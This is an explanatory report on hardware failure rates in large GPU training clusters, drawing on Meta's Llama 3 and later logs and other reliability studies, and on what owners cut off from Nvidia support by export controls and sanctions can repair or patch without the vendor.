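# Hardware failure and loss of vendor support for AI chips under sanctions and export controls

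## What breaks in an AI cluster and what vendor support provides

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. Developers train large models on clusters of thousands of GPUs that run around the clock for weeks or months. Hardware failure is routine at that scale. Meta logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs.

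Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips normally replace defective parts, publish fixes for the software that controls the chips, and send engineers to help operators. US export controls and sanctions cut off that help for some owners, including operators of data centres in Russia and Chinese firms that hold restricted chips. How fast such an owner's cluster shrinks depends on how many chips have lasting failures and how many of those the owner can repair without the vendor.

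### From the chip to the cluster

The central component is the GPU chip, which shares a package with its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies. Nvidia's H100, a typical example, uses the HBM3 generation. Because of the shared package, a technician cannot pull out a faulty HBM stack the way they could a memory stick in a desktop computer.

The package sits on its own small board. Lenovo Press lists the H100 in two forms, a card for a standard PCIe expansion slot and a 700-watt module called SXM5. Large training servers generally use the module. Eight modules mount on one baseboard with four switch chips (NVSwitches), which let every GPU exchange data with every other at 900 gigabytes per second, more than 14 times the speed of a PCIe Gen4 slot, according to Nvidia. A fault in the baseboard or a switch can therefore idle working GPUs.

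The baseboard goes into a server. The DGX H100, the version that Nvidia sells under its own name, weighs 130 kilograms and holds the eight GPUs, two Intel processors, 32 sticks of ordinary memory, network cards, storage drives and six power supplies, two of them redundant. A separate management controller lets staff monitor the machine remotely. In the design that Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes, a 400-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand network joins the servers into a cluster.

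Software can fail too. The driver is the program on the host server that controls the GPU, while firmware is code that runs on the GPU, its board and its switches. On recent Nvidia GPUs, a small built-in processor called the GPU System Processor now does some of the driver's work. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) found that this processor was the most vulnerable GPU component in a University of Illinois system.

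### Why one failure stops thousands of GPUs

Large training runs are synchronous. Each GPU works on its own slice of the data or the model, and at every step the GPUs exchange and combine results before any of them can continue. According to *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a paper on locating faults in such runs, a step advances no faster than the slowest GPU it needs, and if one GPU drops out, the others wait. The waiting also makes the faulty machine hard to find, because the operator may at first see only a timeout, which a healthy machine may have reported. In one production system that Wang cites, engineers needed more than half an hour on average to find the faulty machine by hand, and sometimes days.

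Large jobs suffer most of the disruption from infrastructure failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with a combined 24,000 A100 GPUs. On the larger cluster, infrastructure failures hit 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU running time.

To limit the work lost to failures, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is the complete state of the run. According to *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance, this includes the model's parameters, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts them) and the seeds of the random-number generators. After a failure, the system isolates the faulty part and the run resumes from the last checkpoint. Kokolis and colleagues found that larger jobs typically save a checkpoint every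 hour, so a failure loses half an hour of work on average, or about 2,000 GPU-hours for a job on 4,096 GPUs.

Silent data corruption can get past this safeguard. A GPU returns a wrong number without reporting an error, the wrong number spreads to healthy GPUs when they exchange results, and the next checkpoint may save the corrupted data.

Restarting a job at full size also requires a full set of healthy machines. Restarting the affected processes often clears a software failure, as Wang notes, but after a hardware fault the operator has to replace, repair or exclude the machine. Meta's scheduler moves the job to other servers and keeps the suspect one out of service until it passes its health checks. If it never passes and no replacement part arrives, the operator has one fewer server.

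### Errors, interruptions and permanent losses

Published failure counts cover different kinds of events, which are easy to confuse. A logged error is an entry in a machine's records. Many such errors are transient, such as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory or a network link drops and comes back. Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage*, a guide for support teams, lists the common numbered error messages (Xids) and the recommended response to each, ranging from no action to calling the vendor.

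A job interruption stops a training run but may leave no hardware broken, as when a software bug crashes a healthy GPU. A permanent loss is a GPU that cannot return to service without repair or replacement. Only permanent losses shrink a cluster cut off from vendor support.

A single weak spot can cause all of these in turn. When a row of GPU memory goes bad, the job may crash, but the chip can substitute a spare row, which is called row remapping, and work again after a reset. The supply of spare rows is limited, and under Nvidia's *RMA Policy* the GPU becomes a candidate for exchange once remapping fails, for instance because the affected memory bank has already had eight bad rows remapped.

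### Measuring failure

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by operating time, and the mean time to failure (MTTF) is its inverse. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on Meta's larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller. At the higher rate a single server would run for about five months between failures. A synchronous job stops when any of its servers fails, so the rates add up:

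job MTTF = 1 / (number of servers × failures per server-day)

A job on 4,096 GPUs uses 512 eight-GPU servers. At the larger cluster's rate, 512 × 0.0065 gives 3.3 failures a day, or one roughly every 7 hours. At the smaller cluster's rate, the interval is 20 hours. Kokolis and colleagues report a mean time to failure of around 10 hours at this scale, so the formula is right only to an order of magnitude. For jobs on 1,024 GPUs, they report 7.9 hours, while the formula gives 29. The failure rate also varies over time. On the larger cluster, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year.

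Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes useful progress. Suppose the job above saves a checkpoint every hour, and each save and each restart takes five minutes. A failure then costs 35 minutes on average, five to restart and thirty to redo lost work, out of every 433 minutes. Saving adds five minutes to each hour of progress. The approximation in Kokolis and colleagues' paper puts effective training time at

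(1 − 35/433) / (1 + 5/60) ≈ 0.85

or 85%. This version of the formula neglects the time a job spends queueing for servers, which is reasonable only while healthy ones stand ready.

These figures count failures that stop jobs, including network and file system faults, so they don't show how many GPUs failed. GPU failures do seem to rise with job failures, though. Technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often on Meta's larger cluster as on the smaller one, which is close to the ratio between the two clusters' job failure rates.

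NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, distinguishes repairable systems, which replacement parts can restore, from non-repairable populations, which shrink as members fail. A cluster under warranty is a repairable system. If losing the vendor means losing repairs and replacements, the cluster's GPUs become a non-repairable population, and their reliability must be calculated differently.

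Failure rates also change with age, which reliability engineers draw as a "bathtub curve". The rate starts high because units with manufacturing defects fail early, as IEEE's *Early Life* explains. It then stays low and roughly flat for years, when failures are more or less random, and rises again as materials wear out. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* cautions that the curve is a visual model and that manufacturers rarely have enough data to calibrate it.

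One long public record of ageing GPUs comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that got most of its computing power from 18,688 GPUs (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*). Titan entered service in 2012, and in 2016 its GPUs started failing because a resistor on their circuit boards corroded. The laboratory linked the failures to heat and heavy use. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 of the older units and counted 4,220 failures, or 22%. Failures in which the server lost contact with the GPU peaked when the GPUs were about 3.5 years old. Memory failures had two separate peaks, which does not match the bathtub curve, where failure rates start high, fall, and rise again with age.

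Statisticians still use Titan's GPU failure data. *SSH-Net* (2026), for example, uses them to predict GPU lifetimes from position in the machine. Titan's failure rates do not apply to the H100, which is a much later design. But planning on a steady failure rate is still risky, since one minor board component disabled a large part of Titan's fleet midway through its service life.

### What the vendor supplies, and to whom

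The most valuable part of vendor support is warranty replacement, known as an RMA (return material authorization). Nvidia GPUs usually have a three-year warranty, and the company usually replaces defective ones, according to Reuters' sources in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (July 2025). In its published terms for workstation cards, Nvidia also gives a three-year warranty and promises to repair a defective card or, failing that, replace it. A wave of failures at 3.5 years, like Titan's, would come six months after such a warranty ended.

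Before getting a replacement, the owner has to rule out other causes. Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023) suggests reseating the suspect board, trying a known good one in its place and moving the suspect board to another machine. Nvidia usually also requires a run of its field diagnostic, which the triage guide calls the authoritative test of a GPU's health. The guide refers owners to the company that sold them the system for this diagnostic. For enterprise support customers, Nvidia starts an RMA only after one of its engineers has confirmed the fault and the customer's entitlement.

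A DGX server comes with three years of Nvidia support, which includes remote help, firmware updates, next-business-day delivery of parts in many regions and an engineer to install them. For an extra fee, customers can keep selected spares on site.

Customers can make some repairs without an engineer. The DGX H100 service manual from Nvidia (2025) lists the parts they may replace, including fans, power supplies, drives, memory sticks and network cards. The list does not include GPUs or the GPU baseboard. According to the manual, customers should use only replacements supplied by Nvidia, even for fans, although several of the listed parts, such as drives and memory, are also available from other sources.

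Software is generally easier to obtain. Dell's *PowerEdge* instructions direct owners to Nvidia's public download page for the GPU driver and to open repositories for DCGM, which monitors GPUs and tests their health. Anyone who can reach those sites can install driver updates, including security patches, and run a thorough half-hour check of a server.

Firmware is harder to get. According to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, the packages for DGX machines and the tool that installs them come from the Enterprise Support Portal, which customers can access by buying support. This was still true of the release in Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*. Owners of other brands get firmware through the server maker, and Dell directs its customers to its own support site for H100 firmware. A buyer without a support contract may therefore find it easier to update a Dell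 server than a DGX machine.

Nvidia's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide* limits support to products bought from Nvidia or an authorised reseller. A company that buys a support entitlement cannot transfer it to another company, and the entitlement may end when the hardware changes owners.

### Three kinds of cut-off buyer

Some owners bought their chips lawfully before a control took effect. Chinese customers could buy the A100 for more than two years before US authorities banned its sale to China in September 2022. These owners have genuine invoices and perhaps old support contracts, but BNN Bloomberg reports that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. In any case, a three-year warranty on a chip bought just before the ban would have expired in September 2025.

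Others hold smuggled chips. US authorities banned the H100 from China before its launch, so the H100s now running there most likely arrived in breach of the controls. Their owners did not buy through an authorised channel and have no entitlement to support. Asking Nvidia for help would also risk exposing them, since its entitlement records identify the account and, where applicable, the serial number. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", though the company has an interest in saying so.

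A third group of buyers is under sanctions or located in an embargoed country. These buyers face restrictions because of who or where they are, whatever chip they use. US law sets the exact limits on repairs, parts and updates, but in principle they can lose access to ordinary power supplies and routine driver downloads as well as new GPUs, even for servers they bought legally years before.

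## Failures logged in Meta's Llama 3 run and in later, larger runs

Several well-known estimates of how often AI chips fail are based on one log, which Meta published in 2024 along with its Llama 3 models. It covers 54 days of training the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. The job ran on 16,384 H100 GPUs in 2,048 servers.

### What stopped the Llama 3 run

The run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for firmware upgrades and for changes to the configuration or the training data. The other 419 came unexpectedly, and Meta sorted them by cause:

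| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory (HBM3) | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance on a server | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU SRAM (fast memory on the chip itself) | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU System Processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
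| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU thermal interface and sensors | 6 | 1.4% |
| Storage drive | 3 | 0.7% |
| Power supply | 3 | 0.7% |
| Server chassis, I/O expansion board, CPU, system memory, other dependency | 2 each | 0.5% each |

Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, including suspected cases such as silent data corruption and unplanned maintenance on individual servers. The CPUs and system memory in the same 2,048 servers caused only four interruptions in total.

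One of Meta's percentages does not match its counts. Meta printed 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 interruptions is 35.3%. The shares above are calculated from the counts, which are more likely to be right because they add up to 419, while the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. Meta also wrote that GPU problems made up 58.7% of unexpected interruptions. That figure is the sum of the printed percentages in the six GPU rows, so it includes the same error. Those rows contain 268 interruptions, or 64%. Data Center Dynamics and Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* both repeated the 30.1% figure alongside the counts of 148 and 419.

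Although the job stopped more than eight times a day, effective training time stayed above 90%. Ten percent of 54 days is about 130 hours, so interruptions, planned or unplanned, must have taken less than 17 minutes each on average. Meta had shortened start-up and checkpointing and built tools to diagnose faults quickly. Only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest.

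### From interruptions to failure rates

The log gives enough information to calculate several rates. Fifty-four days are 1,296 hours, so the time between unexpected interruptions was

1,296 hours / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

To compare clusters of different sizes, one has to divide by the amount of hardware as well. The run used 16,384 × 1,296, or about 21.2 million, GPU-hours, which gives

21.2 million GPU-hours / 419 ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption

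The rate was 419 / (2,048 servers × 54 days), or 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 server-days. This is between the rates of the two Meta A100 clusters in the previous section.

The figure that commentators most often turn into a death rate for chips uses only the two largest GPU rows. Faulty GPUs and faulty HBM together caused 220 interruptions. The run's 21.2 million GPU-hours equal about 2,424 GPU-years, so

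220 / 2,424 GPU-years ≈ 0.09 per GPU-year

or 9% a year. Some commentators multiply this by three and conclude that 27% of GPUs fail within three years. Even for a constant failure rate the multiplication is slightly off, since a GPU that has died cannot die again, and the correct figure would be 24%. The larger mistake is to treat each interruption as a dead GPU.

### Why 9% is not a death rate

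An interruption in the "faulty GPU" row does not necessarily mean a GPU was permanently lost. According to Tom's Hardware, the row also includes failures of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, which may originate outside the chip. Row remapping can return a GPU with bad memory to service. One bad GPU can also be counted several times if it stops a job repeatedly before anyone identifies it.

The log can also miss permanent losses. A GPU that fails a health check between jobs or breaks while waiting as a spare does not interrupt the run. Meta also found GPUs that slowed the job without stopping it. The 9% probably still overstates permanent losses, but it is not a strict upper limit. Meta did not publish the number of GPUs it replaced during the run, which is the figure an owner without vendor support would need.

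The research group Epoch AI, in *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, went further and counted all 419 interruptions as GPU failures. It concluded that an H100 fails once every 50,000 hours, or about six years. But the 419 include 54 software bugs and 35 network faults. Counting only the 268 interruptions in the GPU rows raises the interval to about 79,000 hours, or nine years, and not all of those were broken GPUs. The 50,000-hour figure is good enough for estimating how often a job stops, which was Epoch AI's main purpose, but much less useful for estimating how many GPUs an owner will lose.

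Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* quotes, at second hand, a more pessimistic claim from an unnamed Google architect. The architect said that a GPU usually survives one to two years, and at most three, at the 60% to 70% utilisation typical of cloud data centres. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* relies on the same quotation, so it adds no independent evidence.

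If GPUs died at a steady rate and lasted two years on average, about 1,200 of the 16,384 GPUs in the Llama 3 run would have died in 54 days. If they lasted three years on average, about 800 would have died. The log contains only 268 GPU interruptions of every kind, many of them probably temporary, so a steady death rate that high is very hard to reconcile with the data. But the log covers less than two months, so it's still possible that GPUs last well at first and then wear out together in their third year.

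Evidence on older chips is mostly anecdotal, but it counts against a three-year maximum lifespan. The blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* collects some of it. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia began making in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, running at full utilisation. An anonymous commenter reported that an academic cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. None of these reports provides a measured failure rate. Amazon can keep a server in service for years while replacing GPUs inside it, and the old TPUs still running exclude any that have already failed.

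### A later job on 32,000 GPUs

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) includes a second log from Meta, for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job stopped 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. Because it was twice as large as Llama 3's, it still stopped about every two and a half hours, but effective training time reached 95% to 97%.

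HBM became the largest cause of unexpected interruptions, with 155 of 678 (22.9%). Faulty GPU compute, formerly the largest cause, fell to fourth with 50 (7.4%).

Those shares could suggest that memory had become less reliable, so it helps to convert the counts into rates. Salpekar and colleagues don't give the length of the record, but 678 interruptions at 2.3 per 1,000 server-days imply about 295,000 server-days, or some 6,460 GPU-years. On that assumption, the two jobs compare as follows, in interruptions per 100 GPU-years:

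| Cause | Llama 3 | 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| All unexpected interruptions | 17.3 | 10.5 |
| Faulty GPU | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| PCIe device | negligible | 1.9 |
| Software bug | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Network switch or cable | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Communication timeout | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Silent data corruption and numerical errors | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Storage drive | 0.1 | 0.5 |

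HBM interruptions became slightly rarer, but they now lead the list because faulty-GPU interruptions fell to about an eighth of their former rate. Relabeling may explain part of that fall, since the new PCIe category includes GPUs that reported uncorrectable or unusually frequent errors. But even if every PCIe interruption came from a GPU, the two categories together would total only 2.7 interruptions per 100 GPU-years, less than half the old rate for faulty GPUs alone.

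The calculation that produced 9% a year for Llama 3 gives about 3% for the later job. Both jobs used GPUs with HBM3 memory, and the hardware is unlikely to have become three times as durable. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to work on specific GPU failure modes and to "the aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Removing a GPU after its first suspicious fault prevents further interruptions from it, so the interruption rate falls even though the number of bad GPUs stays the same.

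Numerical errors, which include silent data corruption and calculations that return an invalid number, caused 37 interruptions. Meta's engineers traced all of them to seven servers, so each bad server stopped the job about five times on average. Counting each interruption as a broken machine would overstate the losses about fivefold in this category.

Each investigation to find those servers took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta then built a test that repeats the same training several times on a single server, with identical data and settings. A healthy server produces the same checkpoint each time, so any difference reveals a fault that the hardware did not report. An operator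 could run such a test without the vendor's help.

Meta's engineers also wrote software to find the cause of a stalled job. It collects data from every GPU and identifies the one that the others are ultimately waiting for. In a trial with about 1,500 injected failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. A full analysis of a job with 32,000 GPUs takes less than five seconds, far less time than the manual searches that Wang describes.

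Kernel faults and spontaneous system reboots caused 77 of the remaining interruptions. These faults were generally temporary and did no lasting damage, and restarting the affected server cleared the kernel problems. A firmware bug also locked a growing number of storage drives in read-only mode. Meta's automation found the affected servers and removed them from the job.

Meta had plenty of servers to replace those it removed. The Llama 3 cluster contained about 24,000 GPUs, of which the run used 16,384, and Data Center Dynamics reported that the company planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. An owner who cannot buy more GPUs can isolate bad servers just as strictly and will see fewer interruptions, but each removal shrinks the cluster. If seven eight-GPU servers each have one bad GPU, removing them also takes 49 working GPUs out of use unless technicians can rearrange the parts.

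### Restarting one replica instead of 100,000 GPUs

At larger scales, the time needed to restart after a failure also becomes a problem. Salpekar and colleagues measured each step of a restart on up to 98,000 GPUs. Finding replacement machines took up to five minutes if the job returned all its GPUs and asked for a new set. Keeping a few GPUs on standby removed most of that delay. Reopening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

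In total, a restart took up to ten minutes. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes, leaving eight minutes for training:

(18 − 10) / 18 ≈ 44%

This leaves out the work lost since the last checkpoint, so the true figure would be lower still.

Meta's solution divides the cluster into replicas, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. At the end of every step, the replicas exchange and add up their gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust the model's parameters. Ordinary synchronous training does much the same but stops every GPU when one fails. In Meta's version, the healthy replicas wait until a 60-second timeout expires, then continue without the replica that contains the failed GPU.

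Meanwhile the failed replica gets replacement GPUs and restarts. It copies the current state of the model from a healthy replica while the others train the next step. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero, which doesn't change the sum. It then applies the same summed gradient as the other replicas, so its model is identical to theirs. The healthy replicas rarely have to wait for the copying.

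Meta tested this once at full scale, with 98,304 H100s in 12 replicas of 8,192 spread over four data centre buildings. The engineers shut down one replica on purpose, and the other 11 went on at their normal speed per GPU. Assuming that each failure stalls the whole job for three minutes and leaves it with 11 of 12 replicas for another seven, effective training time becomes

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

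The 80% that Salpekar and colleagues report is correct for their assumptions, but the published formula has 11/18 where it should have 11/12. As printed, it would give only 68%.

Nobody measured either 44% or 80% over a long run, so the assumptions behind them deserve some caution. In the test, the job stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and for about another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Counting both stalls lowers the 80% to about 72%. Meta's engineers later found ways to remove two 45-second delays, which would bring the total stall back close to three minutes, but they had not yet repeated the test.

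The result depends even more on the 18-minute interval between failures. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. An 18-minute interval requires a rate of 6.4, nearly three times as high. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, without explanation. With a failure every 50 minutes, the same arithmetic gives 80% for the old method and about 93% for the new one. Replicas help in both cases, but the improvement from 44% to 80% depends on the higher failure rate.

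Dropping and re-adding replicas changes how much data the model sees at each step, which could in principle harm the result. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs with small models and found short-term fluctuations but no clear difference at the end of training. They acknowledge that small experiments may not predict results at full scale.

With this method, the job can continue without a replica, but each replica needs all its GPUs. If one of a replica's 8,192 GPUs fails and the owner has no spare, the other 8,191 sit idle until engineers reorganise the job. Smaller replicas would leave fewer GPUs idle, but each must hold a full copy of the model, so memory limits how small they can be. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

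NVIDIA's *Enhancing Goodput in Large-Scale LLM Training with Nonuniform Tensor Parallelism* describes a more flexible, experimental approach. Normally, GPUs work in groups of equal size, and the GPUs in each group split the calculations for each layer of a model. This method lets a group that is missing a GPU redistribute its work among the rest. Extra power can speed up the remaining GPUs enough to keep pace with complete groups. If the method proves practical, a cluster with failed GPUs could use more of those that still work.

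### Do failures limit the size of training runs?

Epoch AI argues that they don't. Its calculation balances two costs. Saving checkpoints often takes time, while saving them rarely means losing more work at each failure. If a save takes c hours and the job saves every t hours, the share of time lost is

c/t + gλt/2

where g is the number of GPUs and λ is the failure rate per GPU. The loss is smallest at t = √(2c/gλ). For Llama 3, Epoch AI estimates a save time of 2.5 seconds and an ideal interval of about four minutes, which would cost 2.1% of training time.

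Larger clusters fail more often. Epoch AI sets the limit on cluster size at the point where the time between failures equals the time needed to save a checkpoint. With Llama 3's save time, the limit is about 70 million GPUs. Saving checkpoints in the memory of other GPUs would be faster and raise the limit to about 560 million. For larger models suited to larger clusters, Epoch AI calculates a limit of at least 94 billion GPUs, far more than in any planned cluster.

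However, the formula has no term for restarting the job, although Epoch AI includes recovery in the time lost to a failure and estimates it at about five minutes for Llama 3. Meta's measurements suggest that restarts are the tighter limit on cluster size. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 300,000 GPUs would have a failure every ten minutes. Meta's full restart also takes ten minutes, so the job would make almost no progress. Restarting single replicas raises the limit, but Meta's improved method still stalls the job for three minutes, and a cluster of a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes at this rate.

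Epoch AI's conclusion may still be right, since engineers have shortened recovery considerably and part of the remaining delay comes from a conservative timeout. But it depends on further progress in recovery, and the limits in the millions and billions of GPUs are little help in predicting when that progress will be needed.

It also depends on a supply of working machines. Epoch AI considers a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers, with 20 server failures an hour. If replacing a server takes a day, 480 spares, or about 0.4% of the cluster, are enough. Without replenishment, those spares would last one day if no failed servers returned to service. Many would need only a reboot and could return, but those that need a new part would stay out of service.

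### Blackwell clusters

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia GPUs after the H100. Its large systems connect 72 GPUs in a rack so closely that software can treat them as one unit, compared with eight in an H100 server. This speeds up training, but a single fault can disrupt more GPUs.

In October 2026, Meta published reliability figures for its gigawatt-scale cluster in *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), which describes the cluster's first phase. According to a Russian-language summary by ServerNews, *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*, the Ohio cluster initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs. Within a year, Meta reduced this by 99%, to about 11.

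If each of the early interruptions had destroyed a GPU, all 8,000 would have been gone in eight days. One major cause was the wiring, because the cluster has more than 600,000 NVLink connections and a slight loss of signal quality made the links repeatedly stop and re-establish themselves. Meta responded with continuous monitoring and with stress tests that find unreliable connections before a rack enters service.

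Even after these improvements, 11 interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs is high compared with 3.8 for Llama 3 and 2.3 for the later 32,000-GPU job. The comparison is rough because the systems have different designs and Meta may define an interruption differently, but newer hardware has not made failures rarer so far.

Meta also holds many more GPUs in reserve. In each rack of 72, 64 work at any time and the other eight, or 11%, are hot spares. When a working GPU fails, the job still stops, but a spare in the same rack takes over quickly.

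*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) explains how Meta arrived at such a large reserve. The paper models a cluster of 73,728 GPUs in 1,024 racks, each with 36 trays of two GPUs. Under Meta's parameters, the mean time between failures is 20,000 hours for a tray and 10,000 hours for faults that affect a whole rack. At these rates, a failure would occur somewhere in the cluster about every half hour.

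With eight spares per rack, the model predicts that the cluster spends 68.5% of its total GPU time on productive work. This is a stricter measure than the 90% for Llama 3, because it counts idle spares as lost time. Without spares inside the racks, the figure is almost the same, 68.8%, because Meta would then need more complete racks in reserve. Adjusted for speed, the cluster does the work of 61,134 GPUs with the eight spares and 59,821 without them, because the working GPUs can use the electrical power that the idle ones do not need. Quirk and colleagues found that the model differed from a simulation by less than 1%, but the simulation used the same assumptions about failures and repairs.

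One of those assumptions is that a failed tray returns to its rack after 24 hours, so the four spare trays rarely run out. At the model's failure rate, a rack loses a tray about every 23 days. If no failed tray came back, all four spares would be in use after about three months, and the next failure would leave the rack with fewer than 64 working GPUs. The real decline would be slower if a reset, a firmware update or a reseated cable could bring some trays back.

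## Which GPU faults need a patch and which need a new part

A reboot, a driver update or a new GPU may end an outage, but an owner cut off from the vendor can rely only on the reboot. Two long studies, one of Meta's research clusters and one of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, give some idea of how often each remedy is needed.

### Driver bugs on Meta's A100 clusters

The records that Kokolis and colleagues analysed cover 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours on Meta's two A100 clusters, one with about 16,000 GPUs and the other with about 8,000. When a job failed, the researchers looked for failed health checks on its servers around that time and assigned the failure to the likeliest cause. The main causes were as follows, converted here to job failures per 100 GPU-years:

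| Cause | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Server stopped responding, cause unknown | 14 | 37 |
| File system | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| InfiniBand link | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) timeout | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| PCIe error | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| GPU memory error | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Failed row remapping | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| NVLink error | 0.2 | 0.4 |

On the larger cluster, GSP timeouts caused almost twice as many failures as memory errors and failed row remappings combined. In a GSP timeout, the driver sends the GSP a request and gets no response. Meta traced the timeouts to a software change that introduced a bug, and a driver patch fixed it. On the smaller cluster, memory errors were the most common GPU fault.

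Kokolis and colleagues also report that a driver bug was the main cause of job failures on the larger cluster in late 2023, until it was fixed. They mention the bug and the GSP regression separately but cite the same graph for both, so the two may be a single episode.

Meta had Nvidia's help with such problems. The paper thanks Nvidia for developing debugging methods when Meta ran into new difficulties and for helping to triage failures, although it doesn't say who found the regression. An owner without support can still install a finished patch if it can reach the download page. If the fault is a regression, going back to an older driver may also work. But an unsupported owner cannot ask Nvidia to investigate a fault that appears only on its own cluster.

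Other causes were also temporary. In spring 2024 many failures came from file system problems that a new health check had begun to detect, and in early summer a handful of servers with bad InfiniBand links raised the failure rate on both clusters. Such episodes help to explain why the larger cluster's rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, with an average of 6.50. Part of the variation comes from changes in detection, because each new health check reveals failures that Meta had previously missed.

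These swings matter most for large jobs. The mean time to failure was 47.7 days for jobs on eight GPUs and 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024. Kokolis and colleagues project 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384. The Llama 3 run used that many GPUs, though newer ones, and its mean time to failure was 3.1 hours.

In its general form, their approximation of effective training time is

(1 − N × r × (u + t/2)) / (1 + w/t)

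where N is the number of servers, r the failure rate per server-day, u the time to restart, t the interval between checkpoints and w the time to save one, with all times in days. As in Epoch AI's calculation, the best interval is roughly t = √(2w / (N × r)).

Take a job on 12,288 GPUs, about the largest that Meta considered feasible on the bigger cluster. It needs 1,536 servers, so at the average rate it fails about ten times a day, or once every 144 minutes. If restarting and saving each take five minutes, the best interval is 38 minutes, and effective training time is

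(1 − (5 + 19)/144) / (1 + 5/38) ≈ 74%

At 2.5 failures per 1,000 server-days the result would be 84%, and at 17.5 it would be about 57%. The 57% is rough because the approximation assumes that the time between failures is much longer than the time lost to each one. A large job can thus lose more computing time to a driver bug that multiplies the failure rate than to the permanent loss of several percent of its GPUs.

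Faster checkpoints can compensate for a high failure rate. Kokolis and colleagues calculate that this job could reach 90% with either about one failure per 1,000 server-days or checkpoints that take around ten seconds to save. The second option depends on the owner's own software and storage.

### Servers that fail repeatedly

Meta's health checks run every few minutes and immediately take a server out of service if they find a serious fault, such as an uncorrectable memory error, a failed row remapping or a GPU that the server can't reach. Some faulty servers, which Meta calls lemon nodes, pass these checks but keep causing jobs to fail.

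To find them, the engineers looked at each server's history over 28 days, including how many different GPU errors it logged, how often it needed a repair ticket and how often jobs failed on it. Users could also exclude servers they distrusted, but their choices correlated poorly with failures.

Lemon detection identified 40 faulty servers with more than 85% accuracy. The 24 on the larger cluster made up 1.2% of its servers but affected 13% of daily jobs. With detection in place, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%.

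Kokolis and colleagues break down the root causes in percentages that fit a total of 39 cases:

| Root cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| GPU | 11 |
| Ordinary memory stick | 8 |
| PCIe | 6 |
| "EUD", probably an extended Nvidia diagnostic | 4 |
| Network card | 3 |
| BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) | 3 |
| Power supply | 2 |
| CPU | 1 |
| Optical network component | 1 |

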